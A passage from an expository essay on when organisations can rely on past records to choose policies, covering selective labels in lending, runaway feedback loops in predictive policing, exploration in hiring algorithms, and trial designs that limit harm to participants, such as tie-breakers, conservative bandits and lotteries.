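The drug comparisons give a rough idea of which records can meet such a standard. When Wang and Schneeweiss could copy a trial closely, two of the 16 estimates fell outside the trial's confidence interval, and in both cases the records showed a clear benefit where the trial found none. Even records of that quality would only just justify going without a trial in the five-year example. When they could not copy the trial closely, half of the estimates fell outside the interval or could not be combined across databases. To go without a trial on the basis of such records, an organisation would need a much larger estimated benefit or a policy it could easily reverse.

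The sepsis rules don't meet the standard yet. OVISS would change treatment for more than half of patients, and a fairly weak confounder could account for its apparent benefit. If every hospital adopted OVISS without a trial, patients would still bear the risk that it is wrong, and doctors would lose the best way to find out. The agency's case for sending everyone to A is weak for the same reason.

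## When relying on past records is itself unfair

The job-training agency's files show what happened to every applicant, because everyone took one course or the other. A lender's files don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The strongest argument against learning from records rests on it, because the records contain no evidence that the old rule was wrong about the people it excluded.

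A hypothetical lender gets 1,000 applicants a year, of whom 700 have a credit history and 300, many of them recent immigrants, have none. Lending to a group is profitable if more than 70% of its members repay. The lender has always approved everyone with a history, 90% of whom repay, and refused everyone without one. But 80% of the applicants without a history would have repaid, so each year the lender turns away 240 people who would have repaid and loses the profit from lending to that group. Twenty years of its records contain 14,000 outcomes for people with a history and none for people without one, so no analysis of those records can reveal the mistake.

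Keeping a new policy close to past practice can perpetuate past exclusion. Gultchin and colleagues use action clipping, which restricts the new policy to the range of past actions for similar people. If all past applicants of some kind were refused loans, the new policy must refuse similar applicants too.

### Fairness among the people approved

The lender's files can also make its decisions look fair. Suppose that 640 of the 800 applicants in group 1 have a credit history, but only 60 of the 200 in group 2 do. One common fairness test takes the applicants who would repay and compares the share approved in each group. The true shares are 82% in group 1 and 33% in group 2. But the lender knows who repays only among the people it approved, so its files show a share of 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the measured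 gap is always zero when an organisation calculates it only on the people it accepted.

The lender could predict the missing outcomes, but errors in these predictions can affect the groups unequally. Suppose it predicts that 60% of the people it refused in each group would have repaid, when the true figure is 80%. It refused 20% of group 1, so it underestimates that group's overall repayment rate by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. It refused 70% of group 2, so it underestimates that group's rate by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. The lender would calculate a 15-point gap in repayment (84% against 69%), when the real gap is 5 points (88% against 83%).

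Liu and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem in credit algorithms. Tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants.

Approval rates are easier to check because they don't depend on outcomes. The lender's files show that it approved 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, so it can use them to check action fairness but not outcome fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an organisation can infer about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when it observes only some outcomes.

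### Why retraining may not correct the rule

The lender might hope to improve its rule by retraining it every year on the latest loans. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail. In its simulation, a new bank knows applicants' FICO scores, a common US credit score, but not how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank first lends to everyone above a cut-off, then fits a model to the repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%.

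The researchers tested a range of starting cut-offs between 500 and 800, drawing 10,000 scores for each. Some cut-offs below 650 led to nearly the best possible decisions, but when the bank started at 650 or higher, the rule it learned was essentially useless, however much data it collected. The useless rules still approved Black and white applicants at equal rates, so they would have passed a check of action fairness alone.

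Retraining repeatedly does not necessarily help. Imagine a lender that approves only scores above 700, although lending to everyone above 600 would be profitable, and whose borrowers all repay. Many learning algorithms change their decisions only when they find errors in their training data. This lender's data contain none, so the cut-off stays at 700 and someone with a score of 650 is refused every year.

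Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version for a starting rule stricter than the best one. If each round of retraining has at most a small chance of approving anyone the previous rule refused, the chance of ever reaching the best rule is no greater than the sum of those chances. With a 1% chance per round, a lender has at most a 10% chance of finding the best rule within ten rounds.

A rule that is too lenient doesn't have this problem, since the lender will see the defaults and can tighten the rule. The proof also doesn't cover a model that predicts good repayment just below the old cut-off and so starts approving people there. Retraining can therefore work, but it relies on the model being right about people the lender has never lent to.

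### Giving everyone some chance of approval

The invented lender could approve one in ten of the applicants without a credit history by lottery, which means 30 loans a year. Each borrower represents ten applicants, so if 24 repay, the lender would estimate that 240 of the 300 applicants would repay. After one year, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the lender couldn't be confident that the true repayment rate is above 70%. After three years and 90 loans, it would be about 4 points.

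Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy exploring if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The policy doesn't have to be random, since approving every tenth applicant also counts. They prove that an exploring policy can come as close as one likes to the best rule. The policy in their proof approves everyone the best rule would approve, plus a fraction $1/n$ of everyone else, and as $n$ grows the loss from those extra approvals shrinks towards zero. However, a lender that doesn't yet know the best rule can't start with a tiny fraction, because it would learn very little from so few loans.

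Their algorithm works in periods. It gives each applicant a score and converts the score into a chance of approval with a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 without reaching either. The lender approves people by lottery at those chances and sees who repays. The algorithm then adjusts the scoring formula in small steps to increase

$$v(\pi)=u(\pi)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(b_1(\pi)-b_2(\pi)\big)^2,$$

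where $u$ is the average profit per applicant, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two groups' approval rates, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a gap between them counts. Only approved applicants have outcomes, so the algorithm estimates profit from them by inverse probability weighting. The new policy makes the next period's decisions, and the process repeats.

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that society may not tolerate every exploring policy. Approving everyone with a probability of one half would give perfect data, but a criminal court would have to release defendants by coin toss. Even the logistic policy sometimes refuses people who are predicted to repay, which is wasteful for the bank and hard to justify to the applicant. As a compromise, they propose the semi-logistic policy, which approves everyone whose chance of approval under the logistic policy is at least 50% and decides at random only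 for the rest.

In two simulations with invented data, both kinds of exploring policy earned more than retrained cut-offs. In one, lending was profitable in two separate ranges of the score, and the retrained cut-off settled at a point that excluded one range. Exploring didn't always narrow the gap in approval rates. In that same simulation, the more profitable policies had larger gaps unless the researchers penalised the gaps.

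The researchers also simulated parole decisions using the COMPAS records of people in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. The cut-off rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. By about halfway through the 200 rounds, they were ahead even after counting their losses while learning. They also had smaller racial gaps in release rates without any penalty. But the researchers had to treat these records as the whole population, and they admit that the records probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

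Valdrighi and colleagues also model how a loan affects the borrower. In their simulation, people have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by a point after repayment and fall by a point after default. Four methods that ignored fairness or measured it only among approved borrowers left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups' approval rates for people who would repay. A method that explores and corrects for the missing outcomes reduced the gap to 3 percentage points, but the lender, which started with 1,000 units of money, reached 1,246 instead of about 1,625. With a variant that refused anyone whose chance of approval was below 25%, the lender reached 1,326 and the gap was 5 percentage points, which suggests that a lender may not need to include the riskiest applicants.

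### Feedback loops in policing

A decision rule can also distort the records by producing more data about some people than others. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study software that sends officers where past records show the most crime. They model it as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

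If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The system never learns to split patrols evenly. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

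The researchers also ran the model with drug crime figures from Oakland, California, comparing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. In proportion to estimated drug use, the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

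The remedy is to discard records in proportion to how often the police go to each place. If they patrol one neighbourhood on 90% of days and the other on 10%, they should drop 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split in the urn model and in a version of PredPol, a commercial program. The remedy would not correct for officers who record an offence in one neighbourhood but overlook it in another, because the model assumes that discovered crime matches actual crime.

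This remedy does not require police to stop people at random, as long as officers still sometimes visit both neighbourhoods and the department knows how often. Once all the patrols go to one neighbourhood, no weighting of the records can reveal what is happening in the other.

### How a small group can stay underestimated

Employers can keep underestimating a minority without being prejudiced. In Komiyama and Noda (2021), *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, firms take turns hiring one worker each and share data on how past hires performed. The majority and minority are equally skilled, but the firms don't know this and estimate separately for each group how qualifications relate to skill. Early bad luck can make the minority look less skilled than it is.

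If every firm sees one candidate from each group, the mistake tends to correct itself. Sometimes the majority candidate is weak, so the firm hires the minority candidate and everyone learns from the result. But if each firm sees ten majority candidates and one minority candidate, the best of the ten is almost always good, because the chance that all ten are below average is 1 in 1,024. There is then a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, because firms keep passing over minority candidates who were the best available.

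The result depends on firms using separate estimates for each group. If they pooled their data, an unlucky start for the minority would matter less, but pooling would cause other errors if the same qualification meant different things in the two groups.

Komiyama and Noda's remedies only need to be temporary. One is a subsidy for hiring people firms know little about, which ends once there are enough data. Another is the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, a permanent Rooney Rule can make hiring worse because it can take an interview from a stronger second candidate in the larger group. In a simulation of 1,000 hires, dropping the rule after the first 100 produced better results than keeping it or never having it.

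### Exploration in a company's hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked for the same problem at a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. About 40,000 people applied from January 2018 to April 2019. Recruiters read their applications and chose 2,275 people to interview, and the company hired about a tenth of those interviewed.

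The researchers worked out whom two algorithms would have interviewed instead. Both learned from the outcomes of interviews in 2016 and 2017, then updated after every 100 applicants. The supervised-learning algorithm picked the people with the best predicted chance of getting hired. The other, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, explored by adding a bonus for applicants who differed from those already in its data. They also tried the exploring algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and the supervised one with a quota based on the make-up of the applicant pool.

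| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm without demographic data | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Supervised learning with a quota | 19% | about 10% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it, although nobody had programmed it to increase diversity. Exploring may have led to somewhat fewer hires than supervised learning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

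All these figures come from existing records, and no applicant got an interview because of an algorithm. The first column is reliable because the company knew the race and ethnicity of most applicants, whether or not it interviewed them. The second column has the selective-labels problem, so the researchers estimated it by applying inverse probability weighting to the applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

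The assumption of no unmeasured confounders is more plausible here than at the job-training agency, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised information. The researchers also found no sign that overlap was lacking.

As a further check, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, much as the New York study used bail judges. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those the exploring algorithm scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8% of the high scorers and 6.9% of the low scorers. Both differences are in the same direction as the main results, but the one in hiring is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak support for a jump from 10% to 27%.

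The study also couldn't show much about learning. If the exploring algorithm had selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five, it could have learned only from those five. Li and colleagues found no evidence that either algorithm improved over the 16 months. The expected benefit appeared only in simulations, where the exploring algorithm detected sooner that Black applicants had become stronger. And the "hired" outcome reflects the company's own judgement of quality, which may be biased.

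### Granting a chance and withholding one

In a drug trial, exploring can mean giving a patient a worse treatment than they would otherwise have had. A lender or employer usually explores by accepting someone it would otherwise have refused. If an employer interviews an unusual applicant who turns out to be unsuitable, the applicant loses a few hours and the employer loses some staff time. The organisation that gains the knowledge also bears most of the loss, so the objection that exploring burdens people unfairly is much weaker here than in medicine.

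Refusing to explore harms the people already excluded, such as the 240 a year whom the hypothetical lender wrongly turns away.

A loan can still hurt the person who gets it, because a default can leave them with debts and a worse credit record. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation, a default lowers the credit score by as much as repayment raises it, so borrowers gain on average whenever more than half of them repay. That may be too optimistic. If a default does four times as much harm as a repaid loan does good, borrowers gain on average only if more than 80% repay. If 75% repaid, the lender would make money but its borrowers would be worse off on average. Lending to these applicants is easier to justify because they asked for the loan, but the lender should tell them that it is unsure they can repay.

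Sometimes the risk falls on third parties. A defendant released by lottery gains their freedom, but anyone they later harm had no say in the release.

Places may also be limited. Li and colleagues kept the number of interviews fixed, so each extra interview for one applicant meant one fewer for another. The exploring algorithm reduced the Asian share of interviewees from 57% to 43%. The applicants who would lose interviews weren't entitled to them, especially since the recruiters' choices seem to have been poor, but they would still be worse off. The company could avoid this by adding interviews.

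### When to stop relying on the records

An organisation should stop relying only on past records when its old rule refused nearly everyone in some group, no other organisation has outcomes for similar people, and giving them a chance would seldom do serious harm. First interviews are the clearest case. A small loan to someone without a credit history can also qualify if the expected harm from default is low. If the organisation kept learning only from its records, the excluded people would continue to suffer from a mistake that it could discover only by accepting some of them.

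If past decisions were inconsistent, the records may already contain enough approvals to learn from, as they did for the recruiters and for New York's bail judges. The organisation should reweight those approvals before it experiments on new people. Approving people to learn from the outcomes is also hard to defend where a failure could ruin the recipient or endanger others. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy to learn from it may not be feasible when the consequences are severe, and they suggest adapting their method to historical data. Sending extra police patrols to a neighbourhood to collect data raises a different problem, because residents may face more stops that they never asked for.

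The job-training agency mostly compares one course with another. Giving someone one course means withholding the other, so the choice is closer to a drug trial, and the reasons for preferring records to experiments largely still apply. Coaching is more like a loan or an interview. If caseworkers have never offered it to people who have been out of work for over two years, the agency can't tell from its files whether it would help them. It could offer them any spare places without making anyone else worse off, but if every place is taken, giving them one would mean turning away someone whom coaching would probably help.

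## Limiting the harm when an experiment is needed

Suppose the agency has decided that its files can't show whether course B is worth offering, and that some kind of trial would be acceptable. Tossing a coin for each applicant would give the clearest answer. Gentler designs exist, but the agency would learn less from any of them. *Clip-OGD* (2023), a paper on experiments that adjust as they run, proves that no design can both give as many participants as possible the better option and measure the difference between the options as precisely as possible, because precision requires giving some people the worse option.

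### Acting on the current best estimate

The mildest approach is the greedy algorithm, which never explores and always sends each applicant to the course that looks better for them. It can still learn about both courses if applicants differ enough. Suppose A suits people who have worked in offices and B suits people who have worked with their hands. Both kinds of applicants arrive every week, so both courses keep getting students.

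Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out how much variety is enough. They describe each person by a list of numbers, $X$, and assume that the average outcome of each action is a weighted sum of those numbers. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that some $\lambda_0>0$ exists such that for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0.$$

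Here $u$ is one way the current estimates might divide people between two actions. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is close to zero when the people on one side are too alike in some respect for the model to learn its effect. So the condition requires enough variety on both sides, however wrong the estimates are. With two actions, greedy regret grows no faster than $\log T$, the best possible rate, if this condition holds and the actions are almost equally good for only a few people.

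The condition fails in many ordinary cases, such as when each course has a base rate that applies to everyone. The estimates might then favour A for every applicant, and B would get no more students. Suppose the agency knows that 50% of A's students find work, and that only five people have taken B, whose true rate is 60%. There is a 32% chance that at most two of the five found work. A greedy agency would then drop B for good, and every later applicant's chance of finding work would be 10 percentage points lower than with B. Regret would grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

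Raghavan and colleagues instead require a little random variation in every recorded characteristic of every option. Kannan and colleagues had already shown that, with this variation, greedy regret grows at most roughly as $\sqrt T$. Raghavan and colleagues lowered this bound to about $T^{1/3}$ under some extra assumptions. For a million people, the bounds are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The harm the majority could do to the minority in the two-bridge example also nearly disappears, so the greedy algorithm protects both small groups and the person being served.

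*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) is less encouraging. It finds that greedy learning succeeds in the long run only on problems so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed too.

An agency rarely knows in advance whether its applicants are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and keeps checking whether each action has reached a sufficiently varied set of people. If any action hasn't, the algorithm switches to deliberate exploration. A manager could instead treat the failed check as a warning and decide whether to test that action in a trial or drop it.

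### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

The agency could also let applicants choose their own course and randomise only who gets a letter recommending course B. In *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Zhou (2024) quotes guidance from J-PAL, a research organisation that runs many trials in poorer countries. Under that guidance, evaluators of voluntary programmes "cannot and should not force individuals to take up the program", or deny it to anyone eligible.

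Suppose 20% of applicants choose B without a letter and 40% choose it with one. Of those without a letter, 48% find work, compared with 46% of those with one. Dividing the 2-point drop in employment by the 20-point rise in applicants choosing B, as with caseworkers on a rota, shows that B lowered the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points for people who chose it because of the letter. This estimate is wrong if the letter affects employment in some other way, such as by reminding people to apply for jobs (a violation of the exclusion restriction), or if it makes some people reject B who would otherwise have chosen it.

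With 1,000 applicants, letters compare poorly with an ordinary trial.

| Design | Extra people on B | Jobs lost | Standard error of B's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 200 people on B | 200 | 20 | 4 points |
| Trial with 100 people on B | 100 | 10 | 5 points |
| Letters to 500 people | 100 | 10 | 16 points |

Sending letters leaves everyone free to choose, but it leads to as many lost jobs as the smaller trial and produces an estimate three times less precise. That estimate also applies only to people whose choice a letter can change.

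Encouragement can also reach the wrong people. Zhou describes an experiment with SNAP, the US food assistance programme, which told people they were likely to be eligible and, in some cases, offered help from a counsellor. Those who applied as a result were less sick and received lower benefits than the average enrollee. In Zhou's own analysis of text messages reminding people to renew their SNAP benefits, the people who gained most also tended to be the most likely to respond. But this link was weaker for nonwhite recipients, so targeting reminders could leave large gaps in access. Organisations that use encouragement should therefore compare both take-up and outcomes across groups.

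### Lotteries for scarce places

When places are already scarce, allocating them by lottery, which MacKay and Cohn defend, also provides a comparison group. Oregon held its 2008 Medicaid lottery, whose records Frauen and colleagues used, because it had money to add 10,000 adults to a part of the programme closed to newcomers since 2004. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) reports that 89,824 people joined the waiting list and the state drew 35,169 of them. Only about 30% of the winners enrolled, because many never returned the forms and about half of those who did were ineligible.

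Oregon considered a lottery the fairest way to fill places in its health insurance program, according to NBER's page *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. The page adds that deliberately withholding available insurance for research would have raised ethical concerns.

Winning raised the chance of having insurance by 25 percentage points. Finkelstein and colleagues could then estimate the effect of insurance in the same way as the agency would with its letters. In the first year, insurance increased the chance of an outpatient visit by 35% and reduced the chance of having an unpaid medical bill sent to a collection agency by 25%. Insured people also rated their health as better, but an early survey had found about two thirds of that improvement among the winners before they were using more care, so some of it may have been relief at winning.

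The Oregon results apply to poor, uninsured adults who wanted insurance enough to sign up. These adults had an equal chance in the draw but not an equal chance of coverage. *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Hattab, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of winning on take-up varied with age and race.

### Favouring people in greater need

A tie-breaker design would let the agency take need into account when allocating its 300 coaching places, which a simple lottery would not. Suppose the agency scores need from 0 to 100. It could coach everyone above 80 and nobody below 60, and toss a coin for those in between. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that widening this middle band yields more knowledge but less immediate benefit. It also finds that a three-level rule like this one is often not the best choice when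 scores are unevenly spread or the organisation can't treat half the people. The randomised evidence comes only from the band, so the agency would have to extrapolate to the people in greatest need.

Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, let the chance of a place rise smoothly with need. If $p(x)$ is the chance for someone with characteristics $x$ and $u(x)$ is that person's need, they choose $p$ to minimise

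$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(X)}+\frac{1}{1-p(X)}\right]$$

while keeping the average of $p(X)u(X)$ above a chosen level and the number of places within budget. The expression measures how uncertain the estimated average effect will be. A person with a 50% chance adds 4 to it, a person with a 90% chance adds 11, and one with a 99% chance adds 101. Moving the neediest people from 90% to 99% therefore does little for them as a group but makes the programme's effect much harder to measure. The best rule is an S-shaped curve that gives the neediest a high chance, though never certainty.

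Wilder and Welle tried this on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They assumed a hypothetical programme that made bad outcomes 10% less frequent. Their rules achieved 90% of the best possible targeting of need and needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial. Treating everyone above a cut-off and comparing people just above and below it would have needed 4 to 10 times as many, and would have shown the effect only near the cut-off.

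The S-shaped rule still yields the least information about people with very high or very low need. Limiting the difference between Black and white people's access barely reduced precision, but the two groups had similar levels of need in these data. The loss could be larger where their needs differ more. The study also causes some of the neediest people to miss out, one in ten if their chance of access is 90%.

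### Exploring a little way below the cut-off

The lender that has never approved certain applicants can limit how many of them it approves and how far it departs from its usual standard. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh call this bounded exploration in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (2025). A lender with a cut-off of 700 might occasionally approve applicants who score between 650 and 700, but nobody below 650. It revises the cut-off, the lower bound and the share of extra approvals as it learns who repays.

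The lower bound protects the lender from its riskiest loans and the applicants most likely to be harmed by a default. Yang and colleagues prove that their method can still correct biased estimates if scores follow distributions with a single peak. The method relies heavily on this assumption because the lender has no new outcomes for anyone below the bound.

They also suggest intermediate actions, such as a very small loan or an internship. If a small loan is a tenth the size of an ordinary one, a complete default loses a tenth as much. But someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. Suppose 60% of a group would repay a full loan, and half of the rest would repay only a small one. Then 80% repay the small loans. A lender that needs 70% to repay would start offering full loans and lose money, because 40% of the borrowers would default. It should therefore make a few full loans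 as well, to check whether the results of the small ones carry over. Yang and colleagues likewise find that intermediate actions correct the data more slowly than full ones, though they can cost less.

### Staying close to current practice

Conservative exploration limits the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. A common form of the rule is

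$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu(b_i)\quad\text{for every }t,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected outcome, $a_i$ is the action person $i$ gets and $b_i$ is the one they would have got under the baseline policy. A small $\alpha$, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) explains, means that the manager will tolerate only small losses.

Suppose the agency sets $\alpha$ at 5%, and everyone currently takes A, which places 50% of applicants. While the agency knows nothing about B, it has to allow for B placing nobody, so it can send at most one applicant in 20 to B. Once it is confident from the results that B places at least 40%, it can send up to one in four.

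In simulations for *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm sometimes fell below the permitted level. The algorithms that applied the limit at every step never did, but they had more regret.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) uses old data to improve the estimates, but does not let an organisation use years of good results to justify losses from exploration now. An organisation willing to accept a deficit has to state its size openly as a reserve. This seems right for the agency, since jobs found by last year's applicants don't help this year's applicants.

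A limit on the total loss can still allow one person to suffer a large loss. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing algorithms accumulate their allowance for exploration and then use it in one episode, which in medicine can mean one patient. They set a separate limit for each patient. The expected shortfall from exploratory decisions, compared with the best policy known so far, must stay within that limit with high probability, and a later good decision can't offset a bad one.

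The algorithm explores until it has used half of a patient's budget, then returns to the known policy. When a later patient reaches the same condition, it resumes exploring from there, so the exploration is divided among several patients instead of falling on one. In tests on sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, it learned as efficiently as existing methods and exceeded the budget much less often.

The guarantee relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that patients can get from any condition to any other, whatever policy doctors follow, which isn't true if they can die or suffer permanent damage. The second is that no single decision uses up more than half the budget, so the method offers little protection against a treatment that might do serious harm at once.

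### Taking account of what people want

An ordinary trial gives everyone the same chance of getting a treatment, whether they want it or dread it. *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments* (Narita, 2021) proposes setting each person's chances through a simulated market. Every participant gets the same imaginary budget and spends it on chances of receiving each treatment. A treatment is cheaper for people it is likely to help more, and prices adjust until the demand for each treatment matches the number of places. The researchers then mix the result with an ordinary lottery, so that everyone has some chance of every treatment.

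Narita proves that no other design with the same limits could improve some participants' expected results, judged by both their preferences and the predicted effects, without making others worse off. Because the researchers know each person's chance of getting each treatment, they can reweight the outcomes to estimate average effects without bias.

In a simplified example with invented figures, the agency has 200 trial places on B and 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 prefer B and 700 prefer A. An ordinary lottery would assign B to 140 people who prefer A. If people who prefer B had a 55% chance of getting it and everyone else had a 5% chance, that number would fall to 35. But the standard error of B's placement rate among people who prefer A would double, from about 4 percentage points to 8.

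Narita tested the design on data from Kenya, where researchers had randomly chosen which springs to protect from contamination. Their study followed about 1,500 households, and protection reduced diarrhoea among children by about a quarter. Narita calculated that the market design would have improved households' predicted welfare and given estimates similar to the original study's, with similar precision. No household actually received protection this way, and the calculated improvement depends on the accuracy of the welfare predictions.

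People may also misstate what they want. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) warns that people who know the assignment rule will state their preferences strategically. Narita proves that the gain from doing so becomes negligible in a large enough experiment. A sincere preference can still be a poor guide, for instance if applicants choose B because they have heard it is easy.

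### Choosing people with little to lose

More simply, the agency could limit the trial to applicants whose predicted chance of work is at most 2 points lower under B. Suppose B would lower the chance by 2 points for half of the 1,000 applicants and by 18 points for the other half, which gives the average loss of 10 points. If the agency puts 200 people from the first half on B, 200 × 0.02 = 4 fewer people would find work, instead of 20 fewer.

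That figure depends on the same files that the agency considered too weak to settle the question. The applicants with the smallest predicted losses also tend to be those whose losses are underestimated. If the true loss were 10 points for these people too, the trial would still lose 20 jobs. It would be safer to admit only people for whom even a pessimistic estimate of the loss is small.

The agency would also learn little from the trial about everyone else. Suppose the trial correctly finds a loss of 2 points, and the agency decides that B is cheap enough to justify that loss. If it then sends all 1,000 applicants to B, it will lose 10 jobs in the first half and 90 in the second, although the trial's result seemed to imply a total loss of 20. The result supports offering B only to people like the participants. If group 2 is mostly in the excluded half, the agency will have protected that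 group's members from the trial but learned almost nothing about what B does for them.

Small losses are also hard to measure. With 200 people on B and the other 300 eligible applicants on A, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss, the agency would need nearly 10,000 people on each course, or about 40 years of eligible applicants. But a trial this size can rule out a very large loss. If it goes well, the agency can widen it in steps, for instance to people with a predicted loss of up to 5 points.

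### Stopping, compensation and later access

Whatever the design, the agency should decide before the trial what results would end it, and let someone who doesn't gain from continuing decide when to stop, as the UK ECMO trial did with its independent committee. For example, the trial might end if course B is at least 15 percentage points behind once 100 people have finished each course. This rule would end the trial about three times in four if B is really 20 points worse, and less than 2% of the time if the courses are equally good.

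Checking more often protects participants sooner but causes more false alarms. If the courses are equal and the agency applies the usual 5% significance test at five stages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It can keep the overall chance at 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% each time. Stopping early also exaggerates the difference. If a trial stops because B is 15 points behind, the estimated loss will be at least 15 points, even if the true loss is 10. Because results arrive slowly, the agency should enrol people in batches and wait for results between them.

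It is hard to compensate only the people harmed by a trial. If 200 people take B and 40% find work, 120 don't. About 100 of those would have been out of work after A too, and nobody can tell which 20 are out of work because of the trial, so the agency would have to compensate all 120. It could pay them an allowance, as long as the promised amount isn't so large that people short of money feel unable to refuse the trial.

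Offering all 120 a place on A may be more useful. If just one in six of them then finds a job through A, that makes up for the 20 jobs lost in the trial, though some months late. Likewise, if B turns out better, people who took A and are still looking for work should be able to take B. The agency needs to set aside the money before the trial starts, because it can't guarantee these places if they depend on next year's budget.

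Later access also limits what the agency can learn, because the two groups are no longer comparable once people in one switch to the other's option. According to an interview published by the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon), Oregon waited about two years before offering Medicaid to the people who had lost its lottery, and the study covers only those two years. The agency should measure its main outcome before anyone switches, and keep the wait as short as that measurement allows. The guarantee of later access helps most when the worse option only delays a benefit, and it could not have helped the babies who died in the ECMO trials.

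## When learning live from software users is acceptable

An independent committee and a guarantee of later access would be excessive for a website that only wants to know where to put a button. Gultchin and colleagues allow for such cases in their exception for low-impact software that people use naturally and often. But software can have a high impact. One of their own examples is a health app, and a bad update to a health app could lead someone to ignore a symptom. An organisation has to look at the particular product, and the exception can be turned into five tests:

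- A single mistake costs the user little.
- People use the product often, as part of something they were doing anyway.
- Taking part in the learning costs them almost no time or effort.
- The user or the company can undo a mistake.
- The people who put up with the mistakes soon benefit from what the company learns.

A company can check the last test with arithmetic. Suppose a code editor shows a programmer 500 suggestions a day and, to learn, makes 25 of them worse than its best. If each of the 25 wastes a second, the programmer loses about two minutes over a five-day trial. If what the editor learns then saves ten seconds a day, the programmer recovers that time within three weeks. Someone who took course B in the agency's trial would probably gain nothing from what the agency learned, because most applicants come only once.

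These tests miss some harms. If a million programmers lose two minutes each, they lose about 33,000 hours in total, which is a reason to keep the trial small even though each person loses little. Rare, severe harms are worse, since an average can hide them. Small harms can also build up for one person. A feed that holds someone's attention for two extra minutes a day takes about 12 hours a year, and a one-week trial can't show whether that person will find it hard to stop. A mistake that is minor for most people may be serious for a child or someone who is depressed.

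The company also needs a measure that gets worse when its users are worse off. Otherwise it may keep making a harmful change because the numbers look good.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, an AI code editor now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), fits the exception well. Its Tab feature suggests what it predicts a programmer will do next, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company uses these reactions to train the model. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

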